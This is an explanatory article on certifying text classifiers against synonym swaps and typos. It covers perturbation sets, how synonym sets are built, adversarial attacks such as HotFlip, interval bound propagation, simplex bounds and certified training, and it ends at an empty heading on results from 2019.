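# Certified robustness of text classifiers to word substitutions and character edits

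## What a robustness certificate for text claims

A robustness certificate for a text classifier is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every text in a stated set of altered versions of one input. The alterations usually replace individual words with near-synonyms or introduce a few typing errors. Each certificate applies only to one input text, one trained classifier and one set of alterations, so changing any of them requires a new proof.

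A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list. Sentiment classifiers sort reviews into positive and negative, topic classifiers sort news stories by subject, spam filters sort mail, and safety filters decide whether a message to a chatbot is harmful. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which work on numbers, so they represent each word or character as a vector called an embedding (300 numbers per word is a common size). The network passes these vectors through several layers of arithmetic to compute one score per label, then outputs the label with the highest score.

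Very small edits can change that output. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a news classifier that labelled a sentence about the South African township of Soweto marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism" as World, with 57% confidence. Replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the label to Sci/Tech, with 95% confidence. The attack, also called HotFlip, uses the gradient of the classifier's error (how fast the error rises as each input number changes) to estimate which character swap would increase the error most. Such edits barely affected human readers. The median accuracy of paid annotators on the same labelling task fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

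The embeddings are part of the explanation. The network that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked builds each word's vector from its letters, and an exclamation mark inside "past" moves the vector so far that its nearest neighbours are "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor". Classifiers that look up whole words are also sensitive to small edits. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report a film review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" that their classifier labelled negative. Replacing "found" with "discovered" changed the label to positive.

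*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts defences against such edits into three families: adversarial training, certification, and methods that detect, correct or limit the edits themselves. In adversarial training, the largest family, developers add attacked texts to the training data. This usually helps, but how much it helps has to be measured by experiment. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on HotFlip's edits, the attack's success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%, though a stronger attack might have succeeded more often. A certificate has to hold against every attack that stays inside the stated set, including attacks not yet invented.

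### The formal claim

Write x for the input text and f for the classifier, so that f(x) is the label it gives to x. Write S(x) for the perturbation set, the exact set of altered texts that the certificate covers, with x itself among them. The certified claim is then:

for every x′ in S(x), f(x′) = f(x)

Here x′ is any member of S(x), and the claim is false if even one x′ gets a different label. For word substitutions, each position in the text has a synonym set, which contains the original word and its allowed replacements. S(x) contains every text that can be formed by picking one word from each synonym set. This definition is still standard. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) also aim to keep the label constant under all combinations of synonyms.

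The formula requires only that the label stay constant, so a classifier can satisfy it and still be wrong. A program that labels every review "positive" satisfies it for any text and any perturbation set, but is right only half the time on a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Researchers therefore usually require correctness too. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) uses the condition f(x′) = f(x) = y, where y is the true label, and Jia and colleagues call a model robust at an example only if it labels every variant correctly. The distinction matters because checking correctness requires knowing y, which is available for a labelled test set but not for the new texts a classifier handles in use. For those texts, a certificate can establish only that the label is constant.

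A certificate does not show that the label should be constant across S(x). Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie", where they would want the classifier to change its answer. If S(x) included that swap, a certificate would prove that the classifier wrongly keeps the same label. The proof takes the perturbation set as given, so it shows desirable behavior only if the people who defined the set excluded such changes.

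### Why testing cannot establish it

There are usually too many variants to check the claim by classifying each one. If position i permits nᵢ words, S(x) contains n₁ × n₂ × … texts, and this product grows exponentially with the length of the text. Jia and colleagues allowed each word at most eight replacements, and fewer where a language model judged the result implausible. The film reviews in the IMDB dataset then have a median of 10³¹ permitted variants, and the largest set has 10²⁷¹. A review has 10³¹ variants if just 103 of its words have one alternative each. A machine that classified a billion variants a second would need about 300 trillion years for the median review.

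Testing in practice means searching a tiny part of the permitted variants for one that flips the label, and failing to find one proves very little. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) showed this on film-review sentences short enough to check completely. They allowed up to three typos per sentence, each replacing a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, and trained a classifier on examples generated by the HotFlip attack. The classifier labelled 74.9% of the test sentences correctly under HotFlip. But when they ran every permitted variant through it, up to 1.4 million for one sentence, it labelled all the variants correctly for only 25.8% of the sentences. For example, HotFlip had failed to flip the label of "you've seen them a million times", which has 2,951 variants, but changing "seen"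 to "sern" flipped it.

That gap is the largest in their results. For synonym swaps on the same dataset, where no sentence had more than 5,136 variants, the adversarially trained classifier scored 76.8% under attack and 74.6% under the full check. So attacks can be a decent guide to robustness when the perturbation set is small, but they are least reliable for large sets, which are also the ones nobody can check by enumeration.

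### Attacks and proofs approach from opposite sides

The relation between an attack and a proof is easiest to see in terms of scores. Let k be the label that the classifier gives to x. The margin at a variant x′ is the score of k minus the highest score of any other label. Let m be the smallest margin over S(x). If m is above zero, the classifier gives every variant in S(x) the label k, and the claim holds. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification for neural networks in general, states the verification problem in essentially this way, as a search for a minimum.

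An attack computes the margin at the variants it visits. The lowest of these margins is an upper bound on m, the smallest margin over all permitted variants, so if it is negative, the attack has refuted the claim. A verifier, the program that looks for a proof, computes a lower bound L on m and issues a certificate if L is above zero. One way to get L is interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper limits for every activation of the network, layer by layer, over all permitted inputs at once. If the worst variant an attack can find has a margin of 0.4 while L is −0.2, the question remains open. The classifier may well be robust at this text, with a bound too loose to show it, or the attack may have missed a variant with a negative margin.

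A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a text for which the claim is false. It is *complete* if, whenever it withholds a certificate, a variant with a different label really exists. Enumerating the whole set of variants is both sound and complete. Li and colleagues report that complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, which means that every known method for it takes exponential time in the worst case. Methods that save time give up completeness rather than soundness, because a certificate is a proof only if the verifier is sound. When an incomplete verifier withholds a certificate, the classifier may still give every variant the same label.

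A certificate that is sound in theory can also fail on a real machine, because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the precision and even the order of the operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such features of the environment they run in and change their behavior in response. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. The proofs therefore concern an idealized calculation, and applying them to the deployed program takes a further argument. Since the networks were designed to cause such errors, the result does not show that ordinary classifiers have false certificates.

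Some certificates are statistical. Li and colleagues call a verifier *deterministic* if it always withholds the certificate from a text that is not robust, and *probabilistic* if it does so with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small number chosen beforehand. At 99.9% confidence, α is 0.001. The certificate still covers every text in S(x), not just 99.9% of them. The remaining 0.1% is the maximum risk that the verifier's random sampling leads it to certify a text that is not robust. Among 1,000 texts that are not robust, one would expect at most one false certificate.

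Randomized smoothing replaces a base classifier f with the majority vote g of its predictions on randomly altered copies of the input. *CluCERT* (2025), which applies smoothing to large language models, defines g(w) as the label c for which the probability that f(T(w)) = c is highest, where T(w) is a randomly altered copy of the input w. Computing that probability exactly is usually infeasible, so the verifier estimates it from samples. The certificate applies only to g, and f on its own may be as fragile as before.

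### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

Each certificate applies to a single text, although published results cover whole test sets. Suppose a researcher runs an attack and a sound but incomplete verifier on each text in a test set of ten.

| Text | Label correct as written | Label constant over S(x) | Attack flips the label | Verifier issues a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | yes | yes | no | yes |
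| 6 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 7 | yes | no | no | no |
| 8–9 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 10 | no | yes | no | yes |

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels correctly, here 90%. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every alteration in the perturbation set, here 60% (texts 1 to 6). Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and the verifier certifies, here 50%. Text 6 is not counted because the verifier's bound was too loose, and text 10 is not counted because its certificate, though valid, is for a wrong label. Accuracy under attack is 70%, since the attack failed to find the variant that breaks text 7. For long texts nobody can fill in the middle column, so a researcher would know only that robust accuracy lies between 50% and 70%.

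The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack depends on the classifier. Jia and colleagues compared three versions of one network on 1,000 IMDB reviews. They used interval bounds as the verifier and a genetic algorithm as the attack, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly mutates and recombines the most damaging ones. The version trained to be certifiable had 75.0% accuracy under attack and 74.2% certified accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. However, its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% for the normally trained version. The normally trained version had 7.9% accuracy under attack and 0.1% certified accuracy. A third version, whose training data included randomly altered reviews, had 35.2% and 0.3%, which leaves its robust accuracy uncertain by about 35 percentage points. For the certifiable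 network, computing certificates for all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours.

Papers sometimes report accuracy under attack as certified accuracy. Bouri and colleagues report "90.7% certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions and answers in ten topics. This is the accuracy under one particular attack, which they ran only on texts that the classifier had already labelled correctly. In the ten-text example, counting this way gives 7 out of 9, or 78%, while certified accuracy is 50%. The classifier that Bouri and colleagues tested has a clean accuracy of 63.3%, so the attack leaves about 57% of all test texts correctly labelled, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. They also prove an inequality that limits how far the network's output can move when the input changes, but they don't report how many texts it proves robust.

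Most of the results in this field come from a handful of public datasets:

- IMDB: film reviews, often hundreds of words long, with the labels positive and negative; 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank: single sentences from film reviews, usually with the same two labels.
- AG News: news stories in four classes of equal size (World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology); 120,000 for training and 7,600 for testing.
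- SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset: pairs of sentences, where the classifier decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

Certification methods for text came from image classification, where researchers had already used interval bounds to prove that small changes to the pixels leave the label unchanged. In 2019, two groups independently applied the method to text. Jia and colleagues at Stanford certified classifiers against word substitutions, and Huang and colleagues at DeepMind and University College London certified them against both synonym substitutions and typos.

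## How the set of permitted changes is drawn up

Proving that a classifier is robust requires first deciding which changes to permit. For typos, a natural rule is to permit replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard. Synonyms are harder because each word in a vocabulary of tens of thousands needs its own synonym set, so researchers build the sets automatically.

### Synonym sets

The usual starting point is word vectors such as GloVe, which place words close together if they occur in similar contexts. Opposites often do, since "good" and "bad" both appear before "film". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) note in *The King is Naked* that it is not unusual for the vectors of these two words to be close. A plain list of nearest neighbours could therefore include "bad" as a replacement for "good".

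Counter-fitting, a method that Mrkšić and colleagues published in 2016, corrects for this. It takes finished vectors and adjusts them, pulling known synonyms together and pushing known antonyms apart. The known pairs come from PPDB, a database of English paraphrases, and WordNet, a database that lists the senses of each word and gives synonyms for each sense. Jia and colleagues use counter-fitted vectors to build a synonym set in four steps:

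1. Find the word's eight nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors.
2. Drop any neighbour that lies beyond a fixed Euclidean (straight-line) distance.
3. Put each remaining neighbour into the original text, and use a language model to compute the probability of the passage from six words before it to six words after it.
4. Keep the neighbour if the logarithm of that probability is at most 5 lower than for the original passage.

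The last step is lenient, since with natural logarithms it accepts a replacement that makes the passage up to e⁵, or about 148, times less probable. Because of this step, the same word can have different synonym sets in different sentences. Jia and colleagues apply the language model only when they test a classifier. During training they allow all the neighbours, so that the classifier does not become tuned to one language model's scores.

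At least 24,389 of the 50,000 words in the counter-fitted vocabulary have no neighbour within the distance limit, so they have no permitted replacements. Words outside the vocabulary cannot be replaced either, so a classifier could easily be certified as robust by basing its decisions on words that an attacker may not change. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues delete out-of-vocabulary words from the IMDB reviews.

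Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, use a simpler rule. Their synonym set for a word contains every word whose vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, again in counter-fitted vectors. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle θ between two vectors, so it equals 1 when they point the same way. For vectors u and v of length one, as Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, show, it carries the same information as distance:

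‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

A similarity of at least 0.8 is thus a distance of at most √0.4, or about 0.63. Unlike Jia and colleagues' rule, this one has no maximum of eight words and ignores the surrounding sentence. It is also symmetric, as Ye and colleagues' method requires, so if one word is a synonym of another, the second is also a synonym of the first. Lists of nearest neighbours need not be symmetric, because an isolated word may have "film" among its eight nearest neighbours while "film" has eight others that are closer.

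Huang and colleagues choose synonyms by taking word pairs from PPDB and keeping those with matching part-of-speech tags, rather than by using distances. The tags are fine enough to separate singular nouns from plural ones, as well as nouns from verbs. More recently, *CluCERT* has used WordNet as its main source and added vector neighbours and specialist word lists.

### Why swaps start from the original text

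Jia and colleagues adapted their synonym rule from an attack that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. The attack replaces one word at a time and looks up neighbours and language-model scores again in the altered text, so it can replace the same word repeatedly. "Great" might become "big", and "big" might then become "bulky", which is not a synonym for "great". Each step is small, but the meaning drifts, and long enough chains even connect opposites.

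Chaining also makes the perturbation set hard to write down. Changing one word can allow or forbid changes to its neighbours, so the permitted texts depend on the order of the swaps. Jia and colleagues avoid this by computing every synonym set from the original text and allowing one replacement per position. The choices at different positions are then independent, as a verifier needs. Ye and colleagues certify against direct synonyms and follow chains of synonyms only to build a larger pool of words for random sampling.

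### Typing errors and the budget

For typos, Huang and colleagues allow each character one replacement, the character on an adjacent key of an American keyboard. They also limit the number of changes in one text to a budget, δ. They use the same kind of budget for synonyms, whereas Jia and colleagues let every word change at once, and Ye and colleagues do the same in their experiments.

Because each character has one alternative, counting the variants only requires counting the ways to choose positions. If n characters can change, the number of texts within a budget of 3, with the original included, is:

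1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6

The short review "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters. That gives 26 variants with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, which add up to the 2,951 that Huang and colleagues report. The largest sets in their test data are far bigger:

| Dataset and type of change | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, synonyms | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
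| SST, typos | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, typos | 722 | 260,282 | not computed |

The SST typo counts exactly match the formula for a sentence with 205 alterable characters. Synonym counts grow more slowly because a sentence has fewer words than letters, and many words have no permitted synonym. Huang and colleagues could check AG News exhaustively only up to a budget of 2.

This typo model leaves out missing, doubled and swapped letters, all of which are common in real typing. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies against a much wider set, in which an attacker may insert, delete or substitute any character, or any word if the text is split at spaces. The 26 letters of the short review allow 26 single substitutions under the keyboard rule, but 650 if any lower-case letter may replace any other. A wider set contains more texts that differ in meaning from the original, which limits how large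 a useful radius can be.

Even swapping a letter for one on an adjacent key can produce another real word. In one example from Huang and colleagues, "choose your reaction" becomes "choose tour reaction", and the classifier changes its label from positive to negative. Morris and colleagues argue that misspellings preserve meaning as long as readers can correct them. Most people would correct this one, but the adjacent-key rule doesn't check whether readers can correct the changes it permits.

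### Whether the swaps keep the meaning

A more serious problem with the synonym tables is that words have several senses. Huang and colleagues' table permits changing the description of a film from "fails loudly in execution" to "fails aloud in execution". The two adverbs can be synonyms when they describe speech, but here "loudly" means something like "conspicuously". The part-of-speech filter cannot catch the error because both words are adverbs. Jia and colleagues' language-model filter also allows odd replacements. In the altered reviews in their appendix, "worst writing and directing" becomes "toughest writing and directing", and "incredible" becomes "unthinkable".

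Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 word swaps by an attack that draws its synonyms from WordNet. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense the original word had in its sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. For instance, WordNet lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but "urge" can't replace "recommend" in a film review that says "I highly recommend it".

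Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted vectors, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 right-sense synonyms, 1.01 wrong-sense synonyms and 1.55 other forms of the same word. They found no antonyms, which is the result counter-fitting was designed to produce. The other 27 or so words had none of these relations in WordNet, and Chiang and Lee judge most of them to be unrelated. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for certificates, because Jia and colleagues take only 8 neighbours and add a distance limit, and because a word can be an acceptable replacement without being a WordNet synonym. But a stricter threshold would not solve the problem of senses. When Chiang and Lee used cosine similarity to separate right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms, they scored 0.627, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.980 when separating right-sense synonyms from antonyms.

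Readers are the final judges of whether a change preserves meaning. Morris and colleagues tested two attacks that replace words with counter-fitted neighbours, TextFooler and the attack by Alzantot and colleagues. For each combination of attack and review dataset, they selected 100 altered texts that had fooled a classifier and showed each one beside its original to ten crowd workers. The workers rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues had proposed 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and Alzantot and colleagues' attack averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the other attack's.

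The lower rating seems to count against Jia and colleagues' choice of this attack's synonyms, which they made because an earlier human evaluation had found that the altered texts kept their labels. Part of the conflict may come from the question raters were asked, since Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. The rating also applies to the original attack, which chained swaps and used a language model that saw only one word on either side. Jia and colleagues' fixed sets should do better, though the study doesn't show by how much.

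For a certificate, the label matters more than the exact meaning. A review that calls a film's writing "the toughest" is odd, but it is still negative if the rest is scathing. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a study in which 378 adults judged the sentiment of original texts and of texts altered by nine word-level attacks. They correctly labeled 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. For five of the attacks, readers mislabeled more than a quarter of the altered texts. For the other four, their accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy on the originals.

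*Double Perturbation* (2021) is closer to the certification setting, because it uses counter-fitted synonyms and examines the effect of one swap. The study took 100 reviews that its attack had altered until one more synonym swap changed the classifier's prediction. Annotators judged the sentiment before and after that swap. Their answer stayed the same for 71% of the altered reviews, and for 85% when the same swap was made in the original reviews. Some of the disagreement must be ordinary inconsistency between readings, but even the 15% for the original reviews is a high rate for a single swap that is supposed to be harmless.

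All these studies rated texts that attacks had selected because they fooled a classifier. A swap that changes the sentiment is more likely to flip a good classifier's prediction, so the selected texts probably contain more bad swaps than a random sample from S(x) would. Even rare bad swaps matter, though, because a certificate covers every variant in S(x), not just typical ones.

Better word choices may not remove all the awkwardness. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to make the substitutions themselves. They changed the classifier's prediction in about half the cases, but under similar constraints their texts were about as natural and grammatical as the machine-made ones. This suggests that replacing words one by one causes some of the awkwardness.

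### When a certificate proves a mistake

A certificate can prove that a classifier keeps its label even when the label should change, as in the earlier swap of "good" for "bad". Certified accuracy still counts the text as a success if the classifier labeled the original correctly.

In an example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed a review that called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". The classifier, built on the pretrained language model BERT, switched its prediction from negative to positive. Morris and colleagues count this as a successful attack, but the altered review is kinder to the film, and many readers would also switch their judgment to positive. If a synonym set allowed "just" for "hardly", a classifier could be certified on this review only if it ignored the difference between the two words.

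Training for robustness can also make a classifier ignore changes that it should notice. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) tested this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, with two kinds of attack. One swaps in synonyms and succeeds if the classifier changes its answer. The other swaps in antonyms, so that the correct answer changes, and succeeds if the classifier keeps its old answer. Training a BERT classifier only for robustness to synonym swaps cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%, but raised that of antonym attacks by a smaller amount, from 56% to 63%. The experiments included the training method that Ye and colleagues developed for their certificates, so the concern applies to certified training too. However, these results don't show how often a certificate would cover a text whose true label had changed.

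Small budgets solve only part of the problem of bad swaps, though defenders of word-substitution certificates can argue that budgets and context filters keep most of them out. A small budget prevents an attacker from combining dozens of slightly inaccurate synonyms until the text means something else, which is possible when every word may change at once. But even a budget of 1 allows every swap that is bad on its own, such as the one that produces "fails aloud."

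Context filters remove many nonsensical replacements, but they can let through words that change the meaning. A language model measures whether a word is plausible in its place, and "a bad film" is as plausible as "a good film". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) reached the same conclusion from crowd workers' ratings of swapped words with and without their surrounding text. Attacks that used BERT's 48 or 50 most probable words for a position, without checking word similarity, often changed the meaning. Context filters therefore work best alongside word-similarity filters, as in Jia and colleagues' method, which uses counter-fitting to exclude antonyms and a language model to exclude words that don't fit the context.

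Stricter similarity thresholds are the best supported. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of words and found that they generally accepted a replacement only at a cosine similarity of about 0.9. TextFooler's threshold of 0.5 looks too low by this standard. So does Ye and colleagues' 0.8, although it isn't strictly comparable because they process their vectors further. When Morris and colleagues reran TextFooler with the 0.9 threshold, a similar limit on whole sentences and a grammar check, the average rating for preserved meaning rose to 3.94–4.18 on the three review datasets, while the attack's success rate fell from 85–93% to 5–14%.

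Much of the fragility these attacks revealed therefore depended on swaps that readers don't accept. Smaller, cleaner synonym sets would make certificates more meaningful but less impressive, because they would rule out fewer successful attacks. Even with an average rating of about 4, some individual swaps can be bad, and automatic checks will miss some of them. Chiang and Lee found that similarity scores from a widely used sentence encoder, a model that turns a sentence into one vector, were about as high for antonym swaps as for synonym swaps.

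A more direct remedy is to choose replacements that suit each sentence, as does CONCAT, the system presented in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025). In a survey, users preferred its substitutes to those of a competing system and to the benchmark's reference answers. Its substitutions also reduced a text classifier's performance less than the competitor's did. Certification research has mostly kept the older method. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* and the 2026 paper by Bouri and colleagues both define a synonym set as a word's nearest neighbours within a fixed distance, so "loudly" has the same replacements in every sentence.

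## Interval bounds over synonym and typo sets

Once every position in a text has its synonym set, a verifier must cover all the combinations without classifying them one by one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues used it to train provably robust image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018). IBP suits images because each pixel can vary slightly around its original value. Words are discrete, with no word halfway between "good" and "fine", so the two groups that applied IBP to text in 2019 first had to turn a list of words into ranges.

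### The box around a synonym set

Suppose word vectors have two coordinates, a and b, and the synonym set of "good" contains three words. A toy classifier scores a one-word review as 2a + b − 1.2 and labels it positive if the score is above zero.

| Word | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| fine | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| decent | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.30 |

IBP takes the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over the whole set, so a runs from 0.6 to 0.9 and b from 0.1 to 0.4. These ranges describe the smallest rectangle that contains all three points and has its sides parallel to the axes. With 300 coordinates the same construction gives a 300-dimensional box. The score is lowest where a and b are both smallest:

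2 × 0.6 + 0.1 − 1.2 = 0.10

This is above zero, so IBP certifies the positive label. The lowest score of any actual word is 0.30, which makes the bound valid but loose.

If the constant is changed from −1.2 to −1.35, the three words score 0.65, 0.25 and 0.15, so the classifier still labels all of them positive. But the lowest score in the box is −0.05, so IBP cannot certify the prediction. That score occurs at the corner (0.6, 0.1), where no word lies, because the corner combines the a of "fine" with the b of "decent".

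For three words, it would be easier to compute the three scores directly. The box becomes useful when many words can change at once, because each position needs only one box. A 200-word review with 300 coordinates per word needs 60,000 ranges, whether it has a thousand permitted variants or 10³¹.

### Passing ranges through the network

Most of a network's arithmetic consists of affine layers, which multiply their inputs by fixed weights, add up the results and add a constant. To bound such a layer, Gowal and colleagues describe each input range by its centre m and its half-width r. If W is the table of weights and c the constants, then:

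new centre = Wm + c

new half-width = |W|r

|W| is W with all minus signs removed, since a negative weight widens the output range as much as a positive one of the same size. In the toy example with the constant −1.2, the input centre is (0.75, 0.25) and both half-widths are 0.15. The new centre is 2 × 0.75 + 0.25 − 1.2 = 0.55 and the new half-width is 2 × 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.45, so the score lies between 0.10 and 1.00. The lower end matches the earlier calculation.

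An affine layer is usually followed by an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU and the other common choices, sigmoid and tanh, never decrease as their input increases, so we only need to apply the function to the two ends of the range. ReLU turns the range from −0.5 to 2 into the range from 0 to 2.

These two rules cover convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same weights to every short run of neighbouring words. Jia and colleagues added rules for two other kinds of network. One is the LSTM, which processes a text word by word while updating an internal state. It multiplies parts of that state by "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much to keep. With one factor held fixed, the product changes linearly with the other, so its extremes occur where both factors are at an end of their range, which leaves four combinations to check.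 If one factor lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product lies between −4 and 8.

Attention networks compare words by taking dot products of their vectors, which the verifier bounds by adding up the ranges of the individual products. They then use the softmax function to convert the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A word's weight is greatest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible. If the score of word j lies between lⱼ and uⱼ, the upper limit on the weight of word c is:

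exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + sum of exp(lⱼ) over all other words j)

Swapping the upper and lower ends gives the lower limit. For two words whose scores both lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The weights sum to 1, so they cannot both be 0.73. But the next layer receives only the two separate ranges, so its bounds have to allow for that impossible case.

Finally, the verifier checks the scores. With two labels and a single score, it only needs the lower end to be above zero. With several labels, it can take the lower end for the predicted label and subtract the highest upper end among the others, which gives the lower bound L on the margin. This again treats the scores as if they moved independently. Suppose label A scores 3h + 1 and label B scores 2h, where h is an activation between 0 and 1. A's score is at least 1 and B's is at most 2, so L is −1 and there is no certificate.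 But the difference is h + 1, which is never below 1. Gowal and colleagues therefore merge the last affine layer with the subtraction and bound the difference directly, which gave a small but consistent improvement in their experiments.

### Limiting the number of changes

With one box per position, the certificate covers texts in which every word has changed. Jia and colleagues wanted this because their perturbation set allows every word to change. Huang and colleagues allow a budget of only δ changes, and a box cannot represent that limit. Each text with one typo stretches the box at the typo's position, so the box around all the one-typo texts already lets every position vary. For a sentence with 205 alterable letters and a budget of three typos, the verifier would have to prove that the label stays the same even when all 205 letters are wrong.

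Their solution is a different shape, a simplex. For a budget of one, its corners are the original text x and every text p that differs from x by one permitted change, all written as long vectors. The simplex consists of these corners and all weighted averages of them. For a larger budget, Huang and colleagues move each corner δ times as far from the original:

new corner = x + δ(p − x)

The enlarged simplex contains the vector of every text within the budget. If the budget is three changes, a text that uses all three has the vector x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃, where each d is the shift from one change. This vector is the average of the corners x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and x + 3d₃. For a text with fewer changes, the average also includes x.

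The simplex can certify a text that the plain box cannot. Suppose a text scores 0.50 and has ten replaceable words. One swap lowers the score by 0.15, the other nine lower it by 0.05 each, and the effects add up. With a budget of three swaps, the lowest possible score is 0.50 − 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.25. The simplex counts the most damaging swap three times and gives a bound of 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05, which certifies the text because it is positive. The plain box allows all ten swaps and gives −0.10, which is too low to certify it. With a budget of five, the simplex gives −0.25, which is looser than the box. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier can use the higher one.

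An affine function on a simplex takes its extreme values at the corners, and a monotone activation preserves their order. Huang and colleagues can therefore run each corner through the first layer, record the smallest and largest value of every output, and use ordinary interval bounds after that. This also avoids the loose first box. In the toy example with the constant −1.35, running the three words through the layer gives their actual scores. The lowest is 0.15, so the prediction can be certified, which was not possible with the box.

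### Training a network to have tight bounds

IBP proves almost nothing about an ordinarily trained network. Huang and colleagues had enumerated all the variants, so they could check whether the failures came from the bounds or the classifiers. Their normally trained synonym classifier labelled 69.8% of the SST sentences correctly under every permitted swap, yet they report that interval bounds fail to verify most sentences unless the network was specially trained. The classifier was robust on most of the texts that IBP failed to verify.

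Both groups therefore make the bound part of what the network learns. Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. Certified training, as Jia and colleagues write it, uses a mixture:

loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss

The worst-case loss is an upper limit on the loss over all permitted variants. With several labels, it can be computed by setting the true label's score to the lower end of its range and every other score to the upper end. Every step in calculating the ranges is differentiable, so the usual training algorithm can reduce the worst-case loss along with the ordinary loss. Jia and colleagues gave the worst-case loss a weight κ of 0.8 for film reviews and 0.5 for sentence pairs. Huang and colleagues instead apply κ to the ordinary loss and lower it from 1 to 0.25 during training,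 so the worst-case loss ends with a weight of 0.75. Each pass through the training data took Jia and colleagues two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

At the start of training, the ranges are so wide that the worst-case loss is of little use. Gowal and colleagues found they had to start with a tiny box and widen it gradually. For text, Jia and colleagues shrink each box towards the original word by a factor ε, which rises from 0 to 1. With "good" as the original word and the constant −1.35, the lower bound on the toy score is 0.65 when ε is 0, 0.30 when ε is 0.5, and −0.05 when ε is 1.

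Their experiments support widening the box gradually, though the benefit depends on the rest of the schedule. With κ held constant, gradual widening gave the CNN a certified accuracy of 74.5% on their development reviews, compared with 65.3% when the box was full size from the start. The LSTM gained only one percentage point. When κ rose gradually while the box stayed at full size, the LSTM's certified accuracy dropped to 43.7%.

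Word vectors matter even more. Jia and colleagues pass each pretrained vector through a small learned layer before drawing the box around the synonym set. The layer can turn and stretch the space so that the box fits the synonyms closely. In the toy example, a layer that computed the single coordinate 2a + b would give "good" 2.0, "fine" 1.6 and "decent" 1.5. The range from 1.5 to 2.0 has a synonym at each end, so with the constant −1.35 the lower bound would be 0.15, the true minimum. No CNN they trained exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews when they left out the learned layer or drew the box before applying it.

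They also measured the boxes directly, scaling each coordinate's width by how much that coordinate varies across the vocabulary. Certified training made the boxes narrower than those around the pretrained vectors for 78.2% of the words that have synonyms. Normal training did so for 54.5%, so most of the effect comes from training on the bound. Huang and colleagues kept their word vectors fixed, but compared different choices of vectors. Replacing GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones, which place synonyms closer together, increased the number of sentences that IBP could verify by up to 33.2% and slightly reduced clean accuracy.

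Such training can make a crude bound nearly exact. For one of their networks for handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to guarantee that the error rate under attack was at most 8.21%. A much slower solver, which searches for the exact answer, lowered this only to 8.05%. The gap was wider on small colour photographs with a small permitted change, where interval bounds gave 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98%.

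### Results from 2019

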